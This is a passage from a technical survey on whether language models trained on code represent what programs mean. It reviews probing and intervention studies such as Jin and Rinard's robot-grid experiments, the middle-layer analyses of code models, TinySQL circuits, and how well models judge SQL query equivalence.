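If a high probe score reflected something a model uses, we might expect models with higher scores to perform better. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this for English grammar in 32 models. They trained three kinds of probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on which. They measured performance on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

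None of the three probes' scores had a statistically significant relation to overall performance, and the best accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation between models. Among 13 areas of grammar, only the agreement of words like "himself" with their antecedents showed a significant relation. Agarwal and colleagues distrust that result too, because a control probe for a non-grammatical property also predicted performance on one kind of grammar test. They then looked at individual sentences in four difficult test sets. In three of these, for most models, whether the probe identified the crucial link between words matched whether the model got the sentence pair right in only 40 to 60 percent of cases, about as often as two coin tosses agree.

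Agarwal and colleagues studied 32 models, so they could have missed a weak relation, and they did not edit any hidden states. Their result also concerns English, not code. Still, it gives reason not to treat probe accuracy as a measure of how reliably a model handles the probed structure.

A wrong output doesn't prove that the model ignored the information a probe found. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a variable through Python programs in six models. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe could still recover the right one far more often than chance. In 29 to 41 percent of cases, the right value was the model's second choice. The probe never did better than the model's own ranking of possible answers, so the information had reached the output even though a wrong value ranked first.

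### Should equivalent programs stay apart?

One can object that a good model should not be invariant. To continue query B, it has to know that B uses the temporary name o, and it must not use that name when continuing A. Matching a colleague's style or explaining why J runs slowly also depends on wording that J's equivalents don't share. A model that merged all equivalent queries would be worse at predicting text and helping programmers.

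This is right about the whole state, but meaning need only occupy part of it. Suppose that the state splits into a part s(Q) for the meaning and a part t(Q) for the wording. The claims about distance then apply to s alone:

d(s(Q1), s(Q2)) ≤ ε if Q1 ≡ Q2, and ≥ δ otherwise

Suppose A and B differ by 0 in s and 14 in t, and A and C differ by 5 in s and 1 in t. If the two parts are at right angles, the distance from A to B is 14 and the distance from A to C is √(5² + 1²), or about 5.1. A is therefore much closer to C in the whole state, even though s separates the meanings perfectly.

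Trained models represent both the surface form of code and something more abstract. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, probes identified the programming language almost perfectly at nearly every layer of three models. Probes for tags describing what a program is about performed best near the middle layers of the two models built to generate text. If a model represented equivalent programs in different languages identically, probes could not have identified the language so accurately.

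However, nobody knows in advance which part of the state is s, so researchers have to fit it to labelled pairs, and a sufficiently flexible s can compute the meaning from a transcript just as a probe can. An s found with nested queries like B is therefore convincing only if it is simple and also works on kinds of rewriting not used to find it. To show that the model uses s, a researcher would then copy s from the run on C into the runs on A and B, leave the rest of each state unchanged, and check that the model now includes Ben in both answers.

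## Whether meaning can be learned from program text alone

A model can represent what a program means only if it learned to do so during training, and language models train mostly on text. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. Their paper is mainly about natural language understanding, but they also apply the argument to code, where researchers can test it more precisely.

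### The argument from missing information

Bender and Koller imagine training a language model on all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model gets no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. They then ask it to run a program, and conclude that it has no way of knowing how. For code, the argument has four premises:

1. The meaning of a program is the function that takes its inputs to its outputs.
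2. The training data contain the texts of programs, but not their inputs and outputs.
3. Such texts carry no information about how to run the programs.
4. No learner can acquire a relation about which its training data carry no information.

If all four are true, no model can learn the semantics of Java from such data. More text of the same kind would not help, because it would lack the same information.

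Premise 3 is too strong. Programmers often write `price > 10 AND price < 20`, which picks out a range of prices. They rarely write `price > 10 OR price < 20`, because every price satisfies it. A large collection of queries therefore contains evidence about what `AND` and `OR` do, although such evidence may not be enough to determine what they do.

Premise 2 is false of real code because real code includes *unit tests*, which are short pieces of code that check other code. For example, `assert g(3) == 6` passes only if the function g returns 6 for the input 3. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning from unit tests, but only if its developers had given it the ability to recognise and interpret them.

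### What assertions can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much a perfect learner could get from assertions. Their learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any surrounding text, which is far more than a real collection of code offers. From the answers, it has to compute a representation μ(e) of each expression e. A second program, δ, then compares two representations without asking anything further. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of e in the surrounding text κ. The learner succeeds if, for all expressions e and e′ that make sense in κ,

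⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ exactly when δ(μ(e), μ(e′), κ) = 1.

Merrill and colleagues call this *emulation*. They proved that emulation is possible for any *strongly transparent* language, meaning one in which an expression has the same value wherever it makes sense, as in simple sums. To represent 2+2, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each has the same value as 2+2. It stops at "4" and returns that string's position in the order. It returns the same position for 1+3 and a different one for 2+6. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the expression itself.

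Variables break strong transparency, since the value of x + 6 depends on what x is. For this case, Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages that no learner can emulate. The programs look like this, with different numbers in place of 5:

```python
def leq():
    return 5 < M
print(leq())
```

M is either a fixed whole number or infinity, and no text reveals which. The learner has to represent leq() and True so that δ can tell in which programs they have the same value. Suppose M is infinite. Then whenever the learner asks whether leq() equals True, the answer is yes. The learner has to stop asking at some point, say after trying numbers up to 1,000. But if M were 1,001, the learner would have received the same answers and computed the same representations. In a program with 5,000 in place of 5, leq() is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001. Since δ receives the same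 input in both cases, it must be wrong in one of them.

The proof depends on demanding assumptions. The learner must never make a mistake, however large the number in the program. Merrill and colleagues note that if the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range. The learner must also handle infinitely many possible values of M, whereas emulation is possible for any single known value.

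Running the programs would not help the learner either, because each run shows whether one number is smaller than M, just as an assertion does. The theorem therefore limits learning from finitely many examples of any kind, and gives no reason to think text is worse than execution. It also matters little for whole queries, because under a fixed schema, query A means the same thing wherever it appears. Only parts of queries, such as the temporary name o in B, depend on their surroundings.

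### Learning truth values from equations

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested these ideas by training real networks on logical formulas made from T (true), F (false), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not). Each training text equated two formulas with the same truth value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F). No formula consisted of T or F alone, so the texts never gave a formula's truth value directly.

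Wu and colleagues then fed the trained model pairs of new formulas, one formula at a time, and trained a probe to tell from the two resulting vectors whether the formulas were equivalent. For a model that predicts the next token, the probe was right 98.8 percent of the time. On an untrained copy of the model it scored 49.9 percent, so the probe was not working out the truth values itself from a record of the text. On a second model, trained to fill in missing tokens, the same kind of probe did no better than chance. Yet that model put T or F in the right place 95.4 percent of the time, so it had information that the probe could not extract.

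The probe scored about 50 percent unless the training texts included equations that set a formula equal to itself (a = a). Adding those equations raised the score to 92.7 percent, and also adding each equation in reverse raised it to 98.8 percent. Real code rarely states that something equals itself, because programmers have little reason to write it.

Wu and colleagues also changed the semantics so that (¬T) reversed the meaning of T in a neighbouring part of the formula. The grammar stayed the same, but the language was no longer strongly transparent. The probe's score fell to 79.9 percent, so this dependence on context made meaning harder, but not impossible, to learn.

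These experiments come close to testing for equivalent queries, but queries have unlimited possible meanings, while a formula in this language can only mean true or false. The probe therefore needs just one yes-or-no fact about each formula.

### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard looked for the steps of a program instead of its final value. Their programs steer a robot on an 8 by 8 grid with five commands: `move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. `move` does nothing if an obstacle is in the way. Each training text starts with five pairs of grids, written out square by square, and ends with a program of six to ten commands that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs and trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch to predict the next token in the resulting texts.

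The pairs of grids work like unit tests, so premise 2 is false here too. But nobody had given the model the special ability to interpret them that Bender and Koller thought it would need. The texts also never showed the grid partway through a program.

After training, the model wrote programs for 10,000 new sets of five pairs. Of these programs, 92.4 percent produced the right output for all five inputs. The model's programs were shorter on average than those Jin and Rinard had used to make the grids, so it was not simply imitating typical training programs.

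Jin and Rinard recorded the hidden states while the model wrote each program and averaged them over all layers, which gave 1,024 numbers per command. They trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to its starting square and whether it faced an obstacle. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. A linear probe, which computes only weighted sums, scored 63.2 percent, and a network with two inner layers scored 82.3 percent. In the second half of training, these scores rose closely with the share of the model's programs that were correct.

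In the training data, output grids always came after at least six commands, so the model could not simply have recalled the intermediate states for the first five. The larger probe still read the robot's direction correctly 87 to 89 percent of the time for those commands.

### Giving the commands new meanings

The probes could have derived the robot's state from a record of the starting grid and the commands, which is the syntactic record problem. Jin and Rinard's control works as follows:

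1. Keep the trained model, the programs and the recorded hidden states as they are.
2. Reassign what the commands do. In the "flipped" semantics, turnRight turns the robot left and turnLeft turns it right. In the "adversarial" semantics, turnRight moves the robot forward, move and putMarker turn it left, and turnLeft and pickMarker turn it right.
3. Run every program again from the same starting grids, using the new semantics, and note the robot's new states.
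4. Train a new probe to predict these new states from the old hidden states.
5. Compare its score with that of the original probe.

For example, a robot facing north might run the program turnRight, move, move. With no obstacles, it ends up two squares east, facing east. Under the flipped semantics, it ends up two squares west, facing west. Under the adversarial semantics, it moves one square north and then turns left twice, so it ends up facing south.

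If the hidden states hold only the text, a probe should be able to learn the new rules as easily as the old ones. If they hold the robot's actual state, the new probe has a harder task, because it has to convert that state into a different one. These are the scores, in percent, for the robot's current state:

| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
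| One inner layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two inner layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The original semantics scores highest in every row, so Jin and Rinard reject the syntactic record hypothesis. However, the gap to the flipped semantics shrinks from 5.9 points to 1.7 as the probe grows, and the gap to the adversarial semantics is smallest for the largest probe. A larger probe may be better at turning the robot's real path into its mirror image, which would explain the small gap to the flipped semantics. This explains the adversarial result less well, because there the path depends on the commands in a completely different way. The 76.1 percent result suggests that the hidden states also contain much of the program's text.

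### Problems with the control

In *Latent Causal Probing*, a follow-up published the same year, Jin and Rinard (2024) identified two flaws in their own control. The model could see the output grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original semantics, so the original probe would have an advantage even if the model only recorded the text. The adversarial semantics also made the task harder, because putMarker and pickMarker now turned the robot, whereas they normally leave its position and direction unchanged.

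In the original paper, Jin and Rinard tested the effect of the visible outputs by replacing the output grids with empty ones and feeding the model existing programs. The advantage over the flipped semantics almost disappeared. Linear probes scored 54.6 percent for the original semantics and 54.2 percent for the flipped semantics, and the largest probes scored 63.8 and 63.7 percent. The visible outputs may therefore have caused much of the gap. But the model was not trained on empty output grids, so its hidden states may also have become less informative.

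The follow-up used random programs and replaced each output grid with a copy of the starting grid. It also reassigned only three commands: turnRight now turned the robot left, turnLeft moved it forward and move turned it right. The number of commands that affect the robot therefore stayed the same. Probes of all three sizes still did better on the original semantics. For states after six to ten commands, the gap was about 12 points with one inner layer and 15 with two. For earlier and later states, which the training outputs had not covered, it was about 4 points with one inner layer and 7 with two. The gap grew with probe size in these comparisons, so the narrowing in the first experiment is not a general pattern.

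When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the gap was about zero. They attribute this to the similarity between a path and its mirror image, and argue that one positive result from a fair control is enough. They are right that such a result rules out a record of the text that would serve any semantics equally well.

Jin and Rinard found a gap with the three-command reassignment and none with the left-right swap, but a model could produce this result without tracking the robot's position. Suppose it only keeps a running total, adding 1 for each turnRight and subtracting 1 for each turnLeft. A probe can work out the robot's direction from this total and the starting direction. Swapping left and right only reverses the total's sign, so the probe does equally well. The three-command reassignment makes the total much less useful, because turnLeft no longer turns the robot and the probe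 would need separate counts of the two commands. Such a model would have learned something real about the commands but would have no record of where the robot is.

The experiment's design has other limits. The programs have no loops or branches, so the model never has to work out which command runs next. Averaging over layers hides where in the network the information is. Jin and Rinard also did not edit the hidden states, so their results show that the robot's state is decodable, but not that the model uses it to choose commands. Nor did they test whether the model gives similar hidden states to programs with the same effect, such as three left turns and one right turn.

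### Experiments since 2024

*Future Token Prediction* (2024) reused the robot task to compare two model designs, but scored only the finished programs, so it neither confirms nor challenges the probing results. Another task provided evidence that a model uses the values it tracks. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a small model on programs made of assignments such as b = 8, q = b and z = q. The last line asks for the value of one variable. If it asks for z, the model has to follow the chain back to 8 and ignore other chains in the program. The model answered more than 99.9 percent of new programs correctly.

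To find out how the model followed a chain of assignments, the researchers used interchange interventions. They took hidden states from a run in which the chain started with a different number and copied them in, one position at a time. In many programs, copying the state at the right-hand side of an assignment in the chain made the model answer with the new number. The layers at which this worked depended on where the assignment came in the chain. The number therefore passed along the chain from layer to layer, and the model used it to answer.

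Variables like these make a language non-transparent, so the result also shows how little Merrill and colleagues' theorem limits learning in practice. But the task is easier than the robot's in one respect, because the answer always appears in the program and the model only has to find and copy it, whereas the robot's position appears nowhere in the commands. Early in training, the model also learned the shortcut of answering with the number on the first line. The finished model kept some of this shortcut and still handled many programs with the answer on the first line differently from the rest.

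*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) used a cube puzzle, a setting more like the robot's, and edited models' representations as well as probing them. It used linear probes to replace a model's representation of the current cube with that of another cube, then checked whether the model chose a good move for the new cube. This succeeded more often in models explicitly trained on the cube's states. Including the states in the training data can therefore affect how much a model relies on such a representation.

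Some developers now train code models on those states because, according to the survey *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026), predicting code from left to right may fail to capture what happens when it runs. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) reports that Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, was trained on traces from more than 120 million Python functions. These traces contain the intermediate states that Jin and Rinard deliberately left out. If a probe finds a variable's value in Code World Model, the model may have learned to track it from the traces, so the result does not show whether it could have learned this from program text alone.

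## What has been found inside models trained on real code

Jin and Rinard's model was trained only on robot programs they generated for it. Models for everyday software are trained on far more varied code, and researchers can't know how all of those programs relate to each other. But they can test a model on programs whose relationship they do know, such as a function and a copy with new variable names, two solutions to the same problem in different languages, or a loop and the same steps written out line by line. Several studies of this kind report that a model's middle layers depend less on wording than the layers around them. How much researchers can conclude about meaning from this depends on what they compared the equivalent programs with.

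### Equivalent programs in the middle layers

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* examines Llama-3.1-8B, trained on both prose and code, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which specialises in code. The programs come from HumanEval-X, a set of problems with solutions in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. In one test, the researchers replaced variable names with two to seven random characters and kept only the functions that still passed their unit tests. In another, they paired solutions to the same problem in two languages. At each layer, they averaged each program's hidden states into one vector and measured the cosine similarity of each pair.

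In both tests, similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama's 32 layers and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen's 64. The researchers also trained a linear probe to identify the kind of grammatical unit a token belonged to, such as a loop or a function definition. The probe did best in the earliest layers and worst at layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, then improved again towards the output. The study calls the layers where similarity was high and the probe did poorly "concept layers".

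High similarity between equivalent programs would support the claim that they get nearby states if other pairs scored lower, but the study's curves include no pairs of programs that do different things. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* measures the cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs at every layer, using 7,735 solutions to 961 competition problems in eleven languages. Depending on the layer, the average was 0.84 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 0.74 to 0.97 in CodeLlama-7B and 0.94 to 0.98 in the much smaller StarEncoder. Two programs may therefore score 0.9 simply because both are code.

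The scores are high because all the vectors share a large common component. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* subtracts the average vector before comparing programs. It also keeps only programs of 200 to 800 characters, because languages whose solutions differed more in length had less similar vectors. The average solution was 279 characters long in Python and 1,705 in Rust.

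After both corrections, two solutions to the same problem in different languages were still closer to each other than solutions to different problems. The gap was largest from the middle layers onwards, so the common component alone does not explain the mid-layer pattern. In CodeLlama, random pairs were least similar near the middle, so a peak there for equivalent pairs would be even more notable.

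However, a model could easily produce the gap without representing what a program does. Solutions to the same competition problem share a topic, and often constants and the exact words they must print. A model that recognised "a problem about shortest paths, answer YES or NO" would group them together whether or not they were correct.

Solutions to the same problem in different languages are also not especially close. In a retrieval test, the researchers took a solution in one language and ranked 100 candidates in another, only one of which solved the same problem. They first mapped both languages into the vector space of a third, using a rotation fitted on other problems. The score was the average of 1/rank, so a correct candidate earned 1 in first place and 0.2 in fifth. JavaScript worked best as the third language, with an average score of 0.221 across the three models, compared with about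 0.05 for a random order. The correct solution therefore came first in at most 22 percent of searches, although the mapping may have lost some of the information in the original states.

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* does include different programs in a later experiment on detecting clones. It counts two programs as clones if the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds a threshold chosen on separate data. Results are scored with F1, which combines the share of reported clones that are real with the share of real clones that are reported. Llama's best score was 0.823, at layer 9, and Qwen's was about 0.86, at layer 38. Both layers are among the concept layers. If half the pairs were clones, labeling every pair a clone would score 0.667, so the vectors do separate many clones from non-clones. But the study doesn't mention any non-clones chosen to look like clones, and a shared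 topic could again explain much of the result.

### Surface form does not disappear

Despite their name, the "concept layers" in the middle of the network retain information about how the code is written. Probes could identify the programming language almost perfectly at nearly every layer of the three models in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*. The dip in the grammar probe's accuracy doesn't show that grammatical information is lost in the middle layers. Later layers compute everything from the middle layers' hidden states, so any grammatical detail that becomes readable again near the output must have passed through the middle in a form the linear probe could not read.

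Some of the clearest causal evidence in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* also concerns the language a program is written in. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer that outputs one number. The researchers looked for neurons that were active on code in one language and whose output strongly affected the model's prediction error on that code. In Llama they found 315 such neurons for Go, 0.023 percent of the total. Setting their outputs to zero cut the share of Go problems that the model solved within three attempts from 34.8 to 4.3 percent, while the share for Python fell only from 46.3 to 44.5 percent. Removing 315 random neurons instead left the Go share at 32.9 percent, so the drop shows that Llama uses these particular neurons to write Go.

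Another 12,087 neurons mattered in all five languages. With these removed, Llama solved no problems in any language, but removing the same number of random neurons also cut its results to between 8 and 21 percent. Llama may need these neurons to write any working code, so their importance doesn't show that they store what programs do.

### Types and the flow of data

Another way to look for something shared between languages is to pick one concept and find the parts of the model that handle it. *Beyond Syntax*, by North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, does this for variable types in Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B, using generated programs in Python, Java and Go. The attention step in each layer consists of several *heads*, which draw on other tokens in different ways. In each model, North and colleagues found some heads in which a variable's name drew most strongly on the word for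 its type in every example, in all three languages.

They then trained each probe on one language to read a variable's type from the hidden state at its name, and tested it on all three. In Llama 2, the probes were right 95 to 100 percent of the time on languages they had not been trained on. The lowest score was 72 percent, for a Pythia probe trained on Go and tested on Java.

Setting the output of the type heads to zero reduced many of these scores:

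| Probe's training and test language | Llama 2 | GPT-J | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 100 → 55 | 100 → 30 | 100 → 44 |
| Java | 100 → 85 | 100 → 95 | 100 → 98 |
| Go | 100 → 40 | 100 → 85 | 100 → 91 |

So the heads supply much of the type information for Python, while the Java probes can rely on something else, which North and colleagues suggest may be language-specific syntax. However, the probes were trained on intact models, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar states that removing a head creates. The experiment also didn't measure what the model wrote, so it shows that types can be decoded across languages and where that information comes from, but not that the model uses it.

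Shared words could be a simpler explanation for the transfer between languages. Python, Java and Go all use "int" for whole numbers, and they use "str", "String" and "string" respectively for text. If a head copies the type word to the variable, a probe can recognise the word in any of the three languages. Programs in which the type must be inferred from a value would remove this cue. The abstract of *Beyond Syntax* also mentions function scope, the part of a program in which a name is valid, but North and colleagues leave experiments on scope to future work.

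Data flow is closer to what a program does. It records which values a variable's current value came from. In *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden states reveal these links. They compared CodeSSM, a state-space model, with RoCoder, an attention-based model of similar size trained on the same data. State-space models mix information between tokens with learned filters instead of attention.

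CodeSSM and RoCoder were compared using a method without a trained probe, because such a probe might have learned the relations between tokens itself. The method starts with every pair of tokens as its own group and merges neighbouring groups with the same label, as long as the merged group doesn't overlap one with a different label. A new pair then gets the label of the nearest group. By this measure, CodeSSM's states revealed grammatical relations better than RoCoder's and, in the deeper layers, data flow much better. After further training on type inference, CodeSSM lost some of this information, while RoCoder improved on short-range grammatical relations.

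Wu and colleagues traced the loss to filters in early layers, which had shifted towards nearby tokens. CodeSSM had one filter per layer in each direction, and giving it eight raised its F1 score for type inference from 59.2 to 61.2. With 1,024 filters it reached only 60.4, so extra capacity alone does not explain the gain. The improvement fits their diagnosis, but they did not test it by editing hidden states. Many data-flow links join two occurrences of the same variable, so knowing the variable's name would help a model find them.

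### When the model can use an answer

Chen and colleagues tested use more directly. They wrote 24,300 short Python programs whose answer is a single digit, with randomly chosen names, and ran them through sixteen models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt consists of the program and the beginning of a comment that states the value of a variable, cut off just before the digit. A linear probe at each layer tries to read the digit from the last token's hidden state. To find out whether the model can use the same state, Chen and colleagues:

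1. run the full prompt and save the last token's hidden state at one layer;
2. run a second prompt that contains the comment but no code;
3. replace the last token's state at that layer with the saved one;
4. let the remaining layers finish and see which digit they favour, after subtracting the preferences that the second prompt produces by itself.

If the correct digit ranks highest, the later layers can produce the answer without access to the program. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the delay of about eleven layers between the probe's success and the model's is 38 percent of the model's depth. Across the sixteen models, the average delay ranged from 24 to 42 percent of depth.

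Sometimes a probe can read the answer inside a model, but the model never becomes able to use it. When Chen and colleagues increased the depth of nested function calls from one to three, the probe could still read the answer at about the same layer. But the share of programs where the model could use the answer at some layer fell from about 79 to 40 percent, and the share where it also ended with the right answer fell from 61.1 to 2.5 percent. In other programs, the model had a usable answer and then lost it. Copying the earlier state into a later layer restored the right digit in 47.8 percent of these cases, averaged over six kinds of program, so the state affects the output in the way its content predicts.

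Chen and colleagues also compared equivalent programs. One of their examples comes down to this loop, which updates two linked variables four times:

```python
x, y = 3, 4
for turn in range(4):
    x, y = y, x + 1
```

The pair (x, y) goes from (3, 4) through (4, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 5) to (5, 6), so the answer, x, is 5. The other version starts from the same values and writes out the update line four times. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe could read the answer at similar layers in both versions, but the answer became usable more often in the loop version. The way the code was written affected whether the model could use a result that was decodable in both versions. This is evidence that the part of the model's state that matters for the output depends on how the code is written.

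The difference arose partly in the feed-forward networks of the last few layers. In pairs where the model got the written-out version wrong, the researchers replaced these networks' outputs with those from the matching loop. Doing this at layers 25 and 26 corrected 13 of 70 answers. At layer 26 alone, it closed about 60 percent of the gap between the two versions in the correct digit's score, but outputs from an unrelated program closed about 30 percent. So roughly half of the single-layer effect did not depend on the matching loop. Chen and colleagues limit this explanation to one model and to programs with two linked variables.

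### An early comparison with look-alikes

None of these experiments asks whether an equivalent program is closer than one that looks more similar and does something else. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, did ask this, for two older models that fill in missing tokens, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Their programs were real Java functions, but the idea works in any language:

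| Version | Code |
|---|---|
| Original | if price > 10, do X, else do Y |
| Equivalent | if price <= 10, do Y, else do X |
| Look-alike | if price > 10, do Y, else do X |

Ahmed and colleagues compared programs with two altered versions of each. The equivalent version swaps the two branches of a conditional and reverses the condition, so it behaves the same as the original. The look-alike swaps the branches but keeps the condition, so its text is closer to the original but it does the opposite. For each version, they took the last-layer state of a special token that stands for the whole program. On average, the equivalent version's state was closer to the original's than the look-alike's was, by 28 percent in CodeBERT and 16 percent in GraphCodeBERT. Both differences were statistically significant.

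This is evidence that the states distinguish between different meanings even when the wording is similar. But the look-alike also contains a condition that doesn't fit its branches, such as a check that an object is missing followed by code that uses it, so the models may have been responding to an unlikely operator. When Ahmed and colleagues hid the operator in the equivalent version, GraphCodeBERT filled in the correct one 68.3 percent of the time, so it often predicted a different operator from the one in the look-alike. CodeBERT had also been trained to detect replaced tokens. Recognizing which operator fits is part of understanding code, but it is much less than recognizing that two programs always give the same result.

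The later studies of hidden states described above do not repeat this comparison, so they neither confirm nor refute its result. In Dristi and Dwyer's results for CodeBERTScore, from the first section, look-alikes instead scored higher than equivalent programs. Both results can be true, because swapping two branches leaves almost every word in place, whereas Dristi and Dwyer's equivalent programs could be entirely different solutions. The 2023 finding concerns one small rewrite in two models, so it gives little reason to expect the same for queries as different as A and B.

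### Circuits that write SQL

For SQL, the most detailed work on the inside of models is TinySQL, the collection of English requests and matching queries by Harrasse and colleagues. It has five levels:

| Level | What the queries add |
|---|---|
| 1 | SELECT and FROM |
| 2 | sorting with ORDER BY |
| 3 | counts, sums and similar functions, with GROUP BY |
| 4 | conditions with WHERE, in 80 percent of queries |
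| 5 | joins of two tables |

At level 2, "Show employee salaries from highest to lowest" becomes SELECT salary FROM employees ORDER BY salary DESC. Every level has a set of requests with synonyms, and the first three also have a set that uses the exact column names. A ninth set has freely worded requests for level 1. Each set contains 100,000 examples. Harrasse and colleagues trained 20 models on these sets, starting from existing models with 33 million, 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. The smallest, which has two layers, wrote exactly the expected query more than 85 percent of the time on level 3 with synonyms.

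They then looked for *circuits*, small sets of model parts that are enough to perform a task. They changed one element of a prompt, such as a table name, and estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the resulting change in output. They kept the attention heads at the ends of the most important connections and switched off the rest. In a two-layer model trained on level 1, 14 heads recovered 85.4 percent accuracy. A model trained on level 3 needed 18 heads to recover 78.3 percent on that level. In larger models, the selected heads recovered only 5 to 10 percent. Keeping every layer that contained an important head raised this to 71.6 percent for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but that meant keeping 14 whole layers.

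Harrasse and colleagues also used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a longer list. They selected features relevant to the task and kept the heads and neurons connected with them. For the level-3 model on level-1 requests, ten heads and 846 neurons in the first layer recovered 85.7 percent. These circuits overlapped more with those from the first method than random circuits did. They also applied the models' output step to intermediate layers, and the results suggested that early layers identify the kind of request, middle layers find the tables and columns, and later layers assemble the query.

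The experiments that switch off heads provide evidence that the models use those heads when writing queries. But a circuit that produces ORDER BY salary DESC may connect the phrase "from highest to lowest" with those keywords without representing what sorting does to a table. The scoring doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because Harrasse and colleagues require an exact match with the reference query. A model that answered a request for query A with query B would be marked wrong, even though B returns the same customers on every database. The models are also never tested on whether two queries are equivalent, so TinySQL leaves open whether the parts used to write a query would treat A and B alike when the model reads them.

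### What names and topic could explain

In this section, only the study by Ahmed and colleagues compares equivalent programs with programs that look more alike but behave differently. Shared keywords and layout would explain the similarity between a program and its renamed version as well as shared meaning would, and shared topics and constants would explain much of the similarity between programs in different languages. Type words would likewise explain the results of North and colleagues, and repeated variable names would explain the data-flow results.

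Names and topic are poor explanations for what Chen and colleagues found. They chose the names at random, checked each digit by running the program, and changed the model's answers by changing its hidden states. But each digit is the result of running one program on one input. Two programs that both return 5 on one input may return different values on another, and a model can represent the 5 without representing how the programs differ.

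## How well models judge equivalence when asked

Anyone can put queries A and B in a prompt and ask a model whether they are equivalent, even if only the model's developers can see its hidden states. A correct answer can show different things about those hidden states, depending on how the model reached it.

When a model must answer in one word, it computes that word from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. If it correctly judges pairs whose wording doesn't reveal the answer, that state held enough information to answer. But this doesn't show that A and B have similar states of their own. Attention lets the second query's tokens draw on the first's, so the model may compare the two texts piece by piece without storing what either query returns. A wrong answer shows even less, because Chen and colleagues found cases where a probe could recover results that the model could not use.

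A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can draw on that text. Its answer may then depend on conclusions it reached while writing, which were not in its hidden states when it finished reading the queries.

### Early results on SQL

A score means little unless researchers report it separately for equivalent and inequivalent pairs, because a model that calls every pair equivalent gets all the equivalent ones right. Zhao and colleagues reported separate scores for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the later GPT-4o. They took 232 equivalent pairs from Calcite's tests. Each of their 180 inequivalent pairs consisted of a reference query and a model's attempt at that query that returned a different result on a test database.

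One prompt told the models to reason step by step. Another told them to invent a small database, work out both answers on it, and then change its rows to look for a difference. This is a refuter's method, carried out in writing. Some runs added five worked examples. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly:

| Model and prompt | Equivalent pairs | Inequivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|
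| GPT-3.5, step by step | 53 | 63 |
| GPT-3.5, small database | 85 | 67 |
| GPT-3.5, small database, five examples | 87 | 47 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 81 | 85 |
| GPT-4o, small database | 84 | 86 |
| GPT-4o, small database, five examples | 89 | 85 |

With the small database and no examples, GPT-3.5 classified 85 percent of the equivalent pairs and 33 percent of the inequivalent ones as equivalent. With five examples, the figures were 87 and 53 percent. The examples made the model more likely to classify pairs as equivalent and worse at telling the two kinds apart, as the gap fell from 52 points to 34. GPT-3.5 often ignored duplicates and made mistakes when working out answers on databases it had invented. GPT-4o did about equally well on both kinds of pair. However, the two kinds came from different sources, so a model could have told some of them apart by style.

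Singh and Bedathur (2024), in *Can the Rookies Cut the Tough Cookie?*, found a strong bias towards answering "equivalent" in every model they tested except GPT-4. They were surprised that GPT-4 did much worse on Calcite's pairs than the far smaller Code Llama-7B. The bias could explain this, because all the Calcite pairs are equivalent and a bias towards that answer raises a model's score.

Singh and Bedathur also built a harder collection from students' answers to five questions in a database course. The best accuracy there was 61 percent, against 82 percent on simpler queries. Students mostly got the first three questions right and the last two wrong, so answering "equivalent" for every pair from the first three and "not equivalent" for every pair from the last two would be correct on 426 of the 499 pairs, or 85 percent. Even a score far above 61 percent would therefore not show that a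 model had compared the queries.

A model's answer can also change between runs. In *Taming SQL Complexity*, Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran their GPT-4 judge several times to make its verdicts more stable.

### SQL in 2026

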